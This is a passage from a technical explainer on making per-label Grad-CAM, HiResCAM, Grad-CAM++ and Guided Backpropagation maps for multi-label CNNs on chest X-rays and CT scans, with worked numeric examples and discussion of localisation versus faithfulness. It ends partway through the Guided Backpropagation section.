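# Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LIME and SHAP for explaining multi-label CNN predictions on medical images

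## What the model outputs and which score to explain

A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns an image into a few numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, whose settings it learns from examples. Developers train CNNs to detect findings on X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and other medical images. One image often shows several findings. A chest X-ray can show fluid around a lung, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker at once, so a network for chest X-rays usually gives each finding its own score. Each finding it scores is a label, and in multi-label classification an image can have no label, one or several. In the data behind *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a system with 14 chest X-ray labels, about 52% of frontal images and 44% of side views have more than one label.

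A score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) doesn't show which parts of the image produced it. A heat map, or saliency map, is an overlay that shows how important each location is for one label. Grad-CAM builds one from the network's internal feature grids, weighted by their effect on the label's score. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels and lets only positive signals through. LIME hides regions of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP divides a change in score among regions or pixels using a rule from game theory. All four methods start from one number that the network produces, and whoever makes the map has to choose which one.

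### From the image to one logit per label

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The output is a feature map, a grid with high numbers wherever the local pattern matches the weights. A layer has many such sets of weights, and each produces one feature map, or channel. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear operation. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by keeping the average or maximum of each small block. The next convolution then processes the feature maps as the first did the pixels.

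The grids are small by the last convolutional layer. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fed 224 by 224 pixel images to DenseNet-121, a common network, and got 7 by 7 grids. Each cell corresponds to a block of about 32 by 32 pixels, though its value depends on a wider area.

Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. A final linear layer weights the means separately for each label. In notation close to that of *Grad-CAM* (2016), with $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells:

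$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad z_c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k + b_c$$

The result $z_c$ is the logit, the raw score for label $c$. It can be any number, positive or negative.

For example, a toy network might have two feature maps, whose means are 0.8 and 0.1. Effusion has weights 3 and −1 and a constant $b$ of −1, so its logit is 2.4 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.3. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) has weights −0.5 and 4 and a constant of −2, so its logit is −0.4 + 0.4 − 2 = −2. Both labels use the same two feature maps, but with different weights and constants. Averaging also discards position, so the network can score an effusion highly without giving its location.

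### Sigmoid and softmax

The sigmoid function turns each logit into a probability by itself:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the effusion logit of 1.3 gives about 0.79, and the cardiomegaly logit of −2 gives about 0.12. The probabilities need not add up to 1.

Single-label networks, such as those that classify a photograph as a cat, dog or boat, normally end in a softmax rather than sigmoids. The softmax divides $e^{z_c}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit to 3 lowers the other two probabilities to 0.11 and 0.04, although their logits have not changed. With sigmoids, the same change would raise the first probability from 0.88 to 0.95 and leave the other two unchanged. A heat map for a softmax probability therefore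 mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others. A heat map for a sigmoid label avoids this mixing, but the labels still share feature maps, and a change to the image will usually move several logits together.

### Which number to explain

Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, use gradients. The gradient of a score gives, for each input, the rate at which the score changes when that input alone changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the effusion logit by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. Backpropagation computes all of these rates in one backward pass from the score towards the image, multiplying the effects of successive layers. The pass can stop at the feature maps or continue to the pixels. In the toy network, the gradient of the effusion logit with respect to the first mean is its weight, 3. A gradient describes only small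 changes, so it may not predict how the score would change if a whole region disappeared.

So should the gradient be that of the logit or of the probability? By the chain rule, for any pixel or feature value $x$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. It is the same at every location in the image, so the logit and the probability give the same map once the software rescales it for display. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a logit above roughly 17 rounds to exactly 1, so the factor becomes 0 and the map is blank. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at logits a little above 8. *SS-CAM* (2020) attributes poor gradient-based maps from highly confident models to this kind of saturation. For a single sigmoid label, using the gradient of the logit avoids the problem,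 as in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021). Logits are also safer when averaging maps across several networks, because with probabilities the most confident network would contribute least unless each map is rescaled first.

For LIME and SHAP, the choice between logit and probability can change the relative importance of regions, because hiding a region can change the score a lot. Suppose the logit is 8, hiding region A lowers it to 5, and hiding region B lowers it to 2. On the logit scale, the drops are 3 and 6, so B matters twice as much as A. On the probability scale, the drops are about 0.006 and 0.119, so B matters nearly nineteen times as much. Neither result is wrong, and the probability may be the better choice if the question is what would have changed the reported result, but two maps made on different scales are not comparable.

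Summing the logits of all labels is worse, but it is an easy mistake to make because it produces the single number that gradient software requires. The gradient of the sum is the sum of the labels' gradients, so in the toy network it is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the first feature map and −1 + 4 = 3 for the second. A heatmap built on the summed score would favour the second feature map, even though that feature map lowers the effusion score.

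The training loss also mixes labels, but it weights them by their prediction errors. The loss is the number that training minimizes, and in multi-label work it is typically the sum or average of each label's binary cross-entropy. Its gradient weights each label's logit gradient by $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.98 to an effusion that is present and 0.60 to a pneumonia that is absent. The weights are −0.02 and 0.60, so the pneumonia counts thirty times as much as the effusion, and the effusion's gradient enters with its sign reversed. A map based on the loss therefore shows mostly what the network got wrong, and computing it requires the correct labels.

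The score to explain is therefore the logit of one label on one image, with a separate map for each label of interest. Some chest X-ray models take the highest probability across a patient's frontal and side views, in which case the map has to come from the view that gave the maximum.

### The images, the labels and the outlines

Much of the evidence on these maps comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. It has 14 labels: no finding, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and central chest), cardiomegaly, lung lesion, lung opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion, pleural other, fracture and support devices. From the paper's counts, training studies average about 2.4 positive labels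 each. The most common is support devices, which is positive in 56% of them.

The training labels come from a rule-based program rather than from radiologists marking the X-rays. The program searched the written reports for mentions of each finding and recorded it as positive, negative or uncertain. Some findings are often uncertain. Consolidation, for example, is uncertain in 12.8% of training studies and positive in only 6.8%. When Irvin and colleagues counted uncertain labels as positive, their model detected atelectasis better than when they counted them as negative, with an AUC (the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one) of 0.858 against 0.811. *SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) counted them as negative. Two networks trained on the same images can therefore learn rather different definitions of "atelectasis", and their maps may differ for that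 reason alone.

Checking whether a map points to the right place requires an outline of the finding. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outline the findings on CheXpert's 234 validation and 668 test X-rays. The resulting dataset, CheXlocalize, covers 10 of the 14 labels. It leaves out fracture and pleural other, which had fewer than ten test examples each; pneumonia, which is a clinical diagnosis that can't be made from the X-ray alone; and "no finding", which has no location to outline.

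Two measures compare a map with a radiologist's outline. Intersection over union (IoU) requires a cut-off that turns the map into a region. If the outline covers 100 squares of a grid, the map's region covers 150, and they share 50, then together they cover 200 and the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The hit rate, which requires no cut-off, is the fraction of maps whose highest point lies inside the outline. For example, 6 hits in 10 maps give a hit rate of 0.6.

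The measures can disagree badly. Saporta and colleagues show an effusion map that counts as a hit despite an IoU of 0.078. In their example of an enlarged cardiomediastinum, two outlines overlap with an IoU of 0.682, but the point taken as most representative falls outside the reference outline and counts as a miss. Large findings are also easier to hit by chance. If an outline fills a fifth of the image, a random point lands inside it a fifth of the time. Average IoU depends on which images are included. Saporta and colleagues used cases where the finding was present and the model detected it, while Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, also counted false alarms and missed findings, which score zero and lower the average.

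### A correct map of a bad model

Both measures test localisation, meaning how well a map matches a radiologist's outline of the finding. They do not test faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the model used, whether or not that was medically sensible.

In their pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When each training hospital was tested separately, the AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861, so a good part of the network's performance on the pooled images probably came from recognising the hospital.

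A further experiment strongly supports that reading. The team built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

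Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the source hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. These maps explain the hospital network's predictions, not the pneumonia network's, but later accounts, including those of Draelos and Carin and of Wienholt and colleagues, blur the distinction. The pneumonia network plausibly used the token too, but no published map shows this. The hospital network didn't need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 grid cells in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

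Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the token. A map that highlights the token correctly shows what the network uses, but it misses the lung and so has an IoU of zero. A map that highlights the lung would score better and hide the problem. Wienholt and colleagues give an extreme example, an imagined fracture detector that relies wholly on "L" and "R" markers. A method that highlights random patches of bone would score better on localisation than one that correctly highlights the markers.

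Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localisation can come from a bad model, a bad map or both, and that the outlines alone are not enough to tell which. It can also occur when neither is at fault. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, but a network may detect it from its edges alone, so a faithful map of a good model can still overlap poorly with the outline.

Wienholt and colleagues describe an X-ray that their models wrongly scored as pneumothorax. All four mapping methods they tried highlighted a chest tube, which the models could have used as a shortcut because it is the usual treatment for pneumothorax. One of the four, Eigen-CAM, produces the same map for every label, so its agreement is weaker evidence. Because the image has no pneumothorax to outline, it is left out of the hit rate, and every map scores zero on an IoU that includes false alarms, even though the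 maps showed the likely cause of the error.

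## Making a Grad-CAM map for one label

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) weights each feature map by how a stronger presence of its pattern would affect a label's logit, then adds up the weighted maps. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* and designed it to work on a trained network without modification. Each map requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so making separate maps for 14 labels takes little computation.

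### The calculation

For a label $c$, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the network in inference mode (training mode can switch units off at random) and store the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit $z_c$ with respect to every cell of those feature maps. In software, the backward pass starts from a list with a 1 for the chosen label and a 0 for every other label.
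3. Average the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the products cell by cell, and apply a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells.
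6. Normalise the map by dividing it by its largest value, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and lay it over the image in colour.

The ReLU zeroes cells that count against the label. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in photographs, omitting the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.7% to 75.0%. For a medical image, a copy of the map from before the ReLU is still useful, because afterwards a region that lowers the effusion score looks the same as a region with no effect. Reversing the sign of the gradient in step 3 gives a map of the evidence against the label.

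Normalisation gives every non-blank map a fully bright spot, whatever the label's score, so brightness can't be compared between labels. If the map is zero everywhere after the ReLU, normalising it would mean dividing by zero, so software should report a blank map rather than amplify rounding errors into a visible pattern.

### A 2 by 2 example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to fluid and the second to a catheter:

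$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Global average pooling turns each feature map into its mean, which is 1 for both maps. The linear layer has weights (3, 1) for effusion and (0, 2) for support devices, and no bias terms. The effusion logit is 3 + 1 = 4 and the device logit is 0 + 2 = 2.

Raising a single cell by 1 raises the mean of its feature map by 1/4. The gradient of the effusion logit is therefore 3/4 in every cell of the fluid map and 1/4 in every cell of the catheter map. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, so the channel weights are 0.75 and 0.25. For devices they are 0 and 0.5. The two maps are

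$$L^{\text{effusion}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^{\text{device}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The effusion map marks the catheter as well as the fluid. Marking the catheter is correct because the catheter feature adds 1 to the effusion logit. The network may have learned that patients with catheters often have effusions.

Enlarging the effusion map uses interpolation to fill in values between the cell centres. No cell is centred at the middle of the image, where the four cells meet, so that point gets their average, (0 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1, the same value as the catheter's cell. This interpolation produces the smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM maps, and their soft edges don't show where a finding begins or ends.

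### Why the map adds up to the score

The cells of the effusion map sum to 4, which is the effusion logit, and those of the device map sum to 2. This holds for any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Substituting the formula for the mean into the formula for the logit, and changing the order of the sums, gives

$$z_c = \sum_k w^k_c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} + b_c = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^k_c A^k_{ij}\Big) + b_c$$

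The expression in brackets is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Each cell is the exact amount its location adds to or subtracts from the logit. The constant $b_c$ is the only part of the logit not tied to a location.

Apart from the factor $1/Z$, the bracket is also class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) applies the label's weights from the final linear layer directly to the feature maps, without gradients. In the example, CAM gives 12 for the fluid and 4 for the catheter instead of 3 and 1, and normalisation removes the difference. CAM works only on networks that end this way. Selvaraju and colleagues report that converting VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, to that form and retraining it raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

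ResNets and DenseNets, including the DenseNet-121 that Zech and colleagues used to detect pneumonia, end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is equivalent to CAM, and many criticisms of Grad-CAM do not apply there.

The match does require the very feature maps that the network pools, and it is easy to be one step off. Suppose that before the final ReLU the two feature maps were

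$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}-1&4\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU turns these into $A^1$ and $A^2$, so the logits don't change. But the gradient at this earlier point is zero wherever the ReLU outputs zero, which is three cells out of four. The channel weights fall to 0.1875 and 0.0625, and the negative values now enter the sum. The effusion map becomes 0.69 in the fluid's cell and 0 everywhere else. The catheter no longer appears in the map, though it still adds 1 to the logit.

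Real code can have this mismatch. The software behind *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) takes its DenseNet-121 maps from the last dense block. A normalisation step and a ReLU still lie between that block and the pooling, so the maps need not equal CAM. A quick check is to add up the map's cells before the ReLU of step 4, add the constant, and see whether the total equals the logit.

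### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because its features are the most specific to the labels and its grid still keeps some spatial information. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 located objects progressively worse at earlier layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures that many labels share. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the maps differed more between layers where the grid changed size.

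The drawback of using the last layer is its coarse grid, which has only 7 by 7 cells in both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. A nodule that fills 1% of the image covers about half a cell, so the map can't show the nodule's outline, and the map's highest point is accurate only to within about a cell.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for choosing layers. A map can't resolve anything smaller than one cell, and by the paper's geometric argument, a finer layer starts to help when the target covers fewer than about four cells. Four cells are 8% of the image on a 7 by 7 grid and 2% on a 14 by 14 grid. An enlarged heart covers well over four cells even on the coarser grid, while a small lesion covers fewer than four on either.

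Their own method combines maps from layers of different resolution and replaces Grad-CAM's averaging with a more flexible weighting. They tested it on brain MRI scans, where the tumours fill a few percent of the image, and on everyday photographs with much larger objects. On the MRI scans, its hit rate was 71% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best of eight other methods. Combining layers accounted for 21 percentage points of the gain for the smallest objects, but only 1 point for the largest. It may therefore be worth doing for nodules, but there is little reason to do it for a large finding such as cardiomegaly.

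Medical studies take the map from different layers. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), a study of children's chest X-rays, enlarges the 7 by 7 map of a ResNet-50 to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into six lung zones for analysis. Zones are about the finest detail that a 7 by 7 grid can support. The breast and knee study instead averages the maps from the second-to-last and third-to-last layer groups of its ResNet-50. When a map comes from an earlier layer, more convolutions lie between it and the score, and its cells no longer add up to the logit. The finer map is therefore less exact. Anyone who publishes a map should name the layer, because two layers of the same network can give visibly different maps.

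### Heads that weight each location separately

The head is the part of a network after the last convolutional layer. A head with global average pooling gives all cells of a feature map the same weight. Other heads give each cell its own weight in the final linear layer. Grad-CAM can be wrong for these heads because the same pattern can raise the score in one place and lower it in another.

Take a single feature map and its location weights for one label:

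$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to the logit and the top right cell contributes 2 × (−2) = −4, which makes a logit of 4. The gradient in each cell is its location weight. Grad-CAM averages these to (4 − 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by the result:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

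Both top cells are equally bright in the map, although removing the pattern from the right one would raise the logit from 4 to 8. If the right cell's weight were −6 instead of −2, the average weight would be −0.5 and the ReLU would make the map blank, even though the left cell would still add 8 to the logit.

The averaging step causes this, because a single weight per channel can only scale the whole feature map or flip its sign. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the step as replacing the gradient's real spatial pattern with a flat one, and they prove that the flat pattern never approximates the gradient better than the best single pattern would.

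In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after permanently setting to zero every weight that connects the lower 9 rows of its 14 by 14 grid to the head. The bottom 24% of the image could not affect any score, so any positive Grad-CAM value there would be an error. The network still had the right class among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, but Grad-CAM put positive values in the bottom strip.

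They also prove a theorem about a small network with random weights and the same kind of blocked region. With more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected value in a blocked cell is positive wherever the image is not black. This result is weaker than it sounds because the theorem's channel weights are random and centred on zero. A blocked cell is therefore as likely to be negative as positive before the ReLU, and the expected value is positive afterwards because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The trained network is better evidence, because its weights are not random and it still has the fault. Several related methods, including Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, also use one weight per channel and so share the weakness.

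### HiResCAM

The remedy is to leave out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell by its own gradient and only then add up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

For the feature map above, this gives 8 in the top left cell and −4 in the top right, which are their true contributions. The ReLU sets the −4 to zero, so only the left cell stays bright.

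The proof that this works for every network with one final linear layer is short. Such a network computes its logit as

$$z_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{c,ij}A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

The gradient with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so $H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{c,ij}A^k_{ij}$. The network adds up these terms to get the logit. In the special case of global average pooling, every location weight equals $w^k_c/Z$, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM are identical after normalisation. Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the pooled layer of a standard ResNet or DenseNet therefore does not change the normalised map, and any reported improvement probably comes from using a different layer or head.

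The guarantee that the map shows the locations the model used applies only at the last convolutional layer, when a single linear layer follows it. Draelos and Carin say that neither method is certain to mark only relevant places in a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They recommend choosing a suitable network in advance when a trustworthy map is essential.

The guarantee also applies to cells of the feature map, and a cell's value depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers on the overlay. In the blocked VGG-16, only the top 5 of the feature map's 14 rows reach the head. Those rows cover about the top 36% of the image on the overlay, but pixels anywhere in the top 76% can affect the score. A map confined to those rows would be exact about the cells but would leave out a large area of the image that had some influence.

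Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling, because the two methods would otherwise have produced the same maps. They then measured each map's distance from the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was 0 in every class because the true contributions are defined as the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that the averaging error also occurs outside contrived examples.

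Grad-CAM matched the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM, although it is the less faithful method. Its mean IoU was 0.318 against HiResCAM's 0.291 on the ResNet, and 0.294 against 0.289 on the DenseNet. Crowd workers who compared pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread the highlight, and a wider highlight covers more of a large object, so the better overlap is not a reason to prefer Grad-CAM for checking a model.

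### The chest CT study

The most direct medical comparison comes from the chest CT study by Draelos and Carin, which used 36,316 scans labelled for 83 abnormalities and trained on the 80 that concern the lungs and the central chest. Their network, AxialNet, runs a ResNet-18 over the scan in groups of three neighbouring slices. A linear layer with separate weights for each location then scores each group for every label, and the scan's logit for a label is the average of its group scores. Averaging only divides all the weights by the same number, so the HiResCAM guarantee, which Grad-CAM lacks here, still holds.

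The scans have no outlines of individual abnormalities, so Draelos and Carin used organ outlines instead. A program extracted the location of each abnormality from the written report, and other software outlined the two lungs and the central chest. Together these gave an allowed region for each label. For example, a nodule in the right lung should produce a highlight only in the right lung. Their measure, OrganIoU, is the share of the highlighted volume that lies in the allowed region. Despite its name, it is not an intersection over union (IoU), since a tiny highlight anywhere in the correct lung scores 100%.

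They also trained a second AxialNet with an extra penalty, the mask loss, for raising a score with evidence from outside the allowed region. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\log(1-\tilde a_i)$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the HiResCAM value in cell $i$. It grows steeply as a forbidden cell approaches full brightness. The penalty counted for a third as much as the ordinary classification loss. On the test scans, the shares in the correct organ were:

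| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Labels and mask loss | 21.4% | 27.6% |

The study's main result, a 33% improvement, is the rise from 20.7% to 27.6%, which comes from changing how the network was trained, not from replacing Grad-CAM. With ordinary training, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ by only 0.6 points. The gap in the second row is larger partly because the mask loss works directly on HiResCAM maps.

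HiResCAM also mostly did better in smaller runs on 2,000 training and 1,000 validation scans. With AxialNet, it scored 21.5% and Grad-CAM scored 18.7%. Both methods scored 15.7% on a network with a pooled head, where they are mathematically equivalent. Grad-CAM did better on one AxialNet variant that started from random weights, with 15.1% against 14.1% for HiResCAM. Even in the best result, more than 70% of the highlight falls outside the correct organ, so these maps are far from marking abnormalities precisely.

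The difference is clearer in individual scans than in the averages. Draelos and Carin show cases of ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung), opacity in general and aspiration in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. They suggest that some channels respond to light grey tissue. The heart is lighter than the lung around it, so a single positive weight per channel makes the heart the brightest area of the Grad-CAM map, even if the location weights there are small or negative. The two methods gave similar maps for honeycombing and interstitial lung disease.

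HiResCAM also revealed what looks like a fault in the network. When the AxialNet trained on labels alone scored calcified plaque in the great vessels, its map for an overweight patient highlighted fat in the body wall. It gave that patient a probability 170% above the average, compared with 108% above for a thinner patient with obvious plaque. After training with the mask loss, the thinner patient's figure rose to 157% and the highlight moved towards the vessel. This pattern is consistent with the network having used body fat as a shortcut, although it comes from only two patients.

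Together, the two sets of cases show why a Grad-CAM map from this kind of network is hard to interpret when it highlights the wrong organ. The body wall could be bright because the network relied on it or because Grad-CAM's averaging made it bright. HiResCAM removes the second possibility. It can't reveal when the network relies on a misleading feature in the right place, such as compression artefacts inside the lung, because no heat map shows what the network computed from a location.

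### Several instances of one finding

One label can apply to several places in an image, such as effusions on both sides of an X-ray or a dozen nodules on a CT scan. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) is designed to make every such instance visible. In its motivating toy example, three feature maps each respond to one instance of an object, and the instances cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in the covered cells and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradient over the whole grid gives the maps weights in the ratio 15:4:2, so the largest instance appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest. Weighting each covered cell in inverse proportion to the size of its instance would give all three maps a weight of 1.

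Grad-CAM++ generalises this by replacing the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),\qquad a^{kc}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}}$$

The factor $a^{kc}_{ij}$ is zero where the gradient is zero. The rest of the calculation is the same as in Grad-CAM.

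The toy example depends on gradients that vanish outside the object. With global average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM already gives a small instance as much weight as a large one and doesn't need the Grad-CAM++ correction. Applying Grad-CAM++ to the fluid and catheter example makes the map less accurate. The channel weights become 3/5 and 1/3, and the effusion map has values of 2.4 for the fluid and 1.33 for the catheter. The catheter looks more than half as important as the fluid, although it contributes only a third as much. In a real network with about a thousand channels, each channel contributes far less, so this distortion is much smaller.

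Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, doubt that Grad-CAM++'s weighting works as intended, even in cases where Grad-CAM needs correcting. They object that the derivation solves for many unknown factors from one equation per class and treats those factors as constants when they aren't. They compare this to "solving" $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$. They also computed the factors for VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs. Nearly all were close to 1/2, which makes the weighting almost uniform. A few were extreme, reaching 559,241 and −1,398,101, because the denominator can approach zero.

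If the factors are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ differs from Grad-CAM essentially only in dropping negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas tested this by dimming each photograph according to its map and measuring the probability the network still gave the right class. With maps made from logit gradients, that probability was on average 1.24 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM. The factor was 1.16 for Grad-CAM with positive gradients only, so most of the increase came from dropping the negative gradients. Maps can also score higher on this test by leaving more of the photograph visible, so a higher factor doesn't show that a map is more faithful.

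Dropping negative gradients can make a map misleading when an image carries several labels. Suppose that in one cell a channel for dense tissue adds 3 to the effusion score and a channel for metal edges subtracts 4, because the dense object is a pacemaker. Grad-CAM leaves the cell dark, which is correct with a pooled head. Keeping only positive gradients would highlight the cell as evidence for effusion. Lerma and Lucas also found software that drops negative gradients but still labels the result Grad-CAM, so it helps to read the code before comparing maps from two packages.

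*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the many other variants, concludes that each improves a different part of the calculation and that none is best overall. When a finding appears in several places, the map may be incomplete because of the network itself. Draelos and Carin report that some AxialNet maps marked only one of many nodules, or ground-glass opacity in only one lung when both had it. They attribute this to the network's tendency to rely on small, distinctive regions. One clear nodule can be enough for a high score, and a faithful map then marks only that nodule.

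## Making a Guided Backpropagation map and testing whether it depends on the label

Guided Backpropagation carries a label's score back to the pixels, so its maps have the same resolution as the image. They can show thin lines, such as a vessel wall or the edge of a rib, that a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map can't. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for a network built almost entirely from convolutions. The method changes the ordinary gradient in a way that makes the maps sharp but also removes most of the difference between one label's map and another's.

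### The rule at each ReLU

The simplest pixel-level map is the plain gradient of the logit, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through it only where its input was positive in the forward pass.

Deconvolution, the method of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), runs the network's operations in reverse and applies the ReLU to the signal travelling backwards. A gradient passes if it is positive, whatever the forward input was. Guided Backpropagation imposes both conditions, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the three rules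 in one form. With $y$ for the ReLU's forward input, $R$ for the gradient that arrives from the layers above, and $T$ for the gradient that continues towards the image, the guided rule is

$$T = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R$$

where each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Dropping the second condition gives the plain gradient, and dropping the first gives deconvolution. Four cases cover everything that can happen at a ReLU:

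| Forward input | Incoming gradient | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because deconvolution gets its image-specific information from max-pooling layers, and their network had no such layers. The forward condition supplies that information from the ReLUs instead.

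To make a map for one label:

1. Switch every ReLU to the guided rule for the backward pass and leave all other layers as they are.
2. Run the image forward and start the backward pass from the chosen label's logit, as for Grad-CAM, but continue to the pixels.
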